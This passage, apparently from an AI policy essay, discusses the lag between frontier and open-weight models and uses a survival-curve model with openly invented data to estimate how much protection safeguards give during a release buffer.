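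The gap may change, and extending a trend line is a risky way to predict how. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a line to one index and projected that the gap would shrink to zero on that date. Dborin then repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks and found that the average gap was flat at just under five months. On the projected date, Raschka's comparison, which used a related index, still showed a gap of about three months.

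With the invented data of four defeats in 40 detector-months, the chance that a safeguard outlasts the buffer is 75% for a buffer of three months, 62% for five and 52% for seven. A longer buffer makes the safeguard more likely to fail before it ends, yet the safeguard provides more protection in total. The average protected time in a buffer of B months is the area under the survival curve up to B:

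(40 ÷ 3) × [1 − (40 ÷ (40 + B))³]

With a five-month buffer, this comes to 4.0 months. Halving the number of defeats, to two in 40 months, would raise it to only 4.4 months. Lengthening the buffer to seven months would raise it to 5.1 months with the same safeguard. If the real figures are similar, delaying the release of equally capable open-weight models by two months would help more than making safeguards twice as hard to defeat.

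Toner favours limited delays of this kind. The other way to lengthen the buffer is to forecast dangerous abilities earlier, so that people can start preparing before a model has them. Neither is sure to be enough. A new technique might suddenly make already-downloaded models much better at hacking, which would end the buffer early. Some preparations, such as reworking the security of power and water companies, could take longer than any available buffer.

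Expected protection is lower if safeguards fall into a weak group and a strong one. In the earlier example, half last a week on average and half last two years. A single constant hazard based on their overall average would predict 4.1 months of protection in a five-month buffer. The real average is 2.4 months, because each weak safeguard provides only about a week. Making the strong half last four years instead of two would add only about four days to that average, while bringing the weak half up to the level of the strong half would add about two months.
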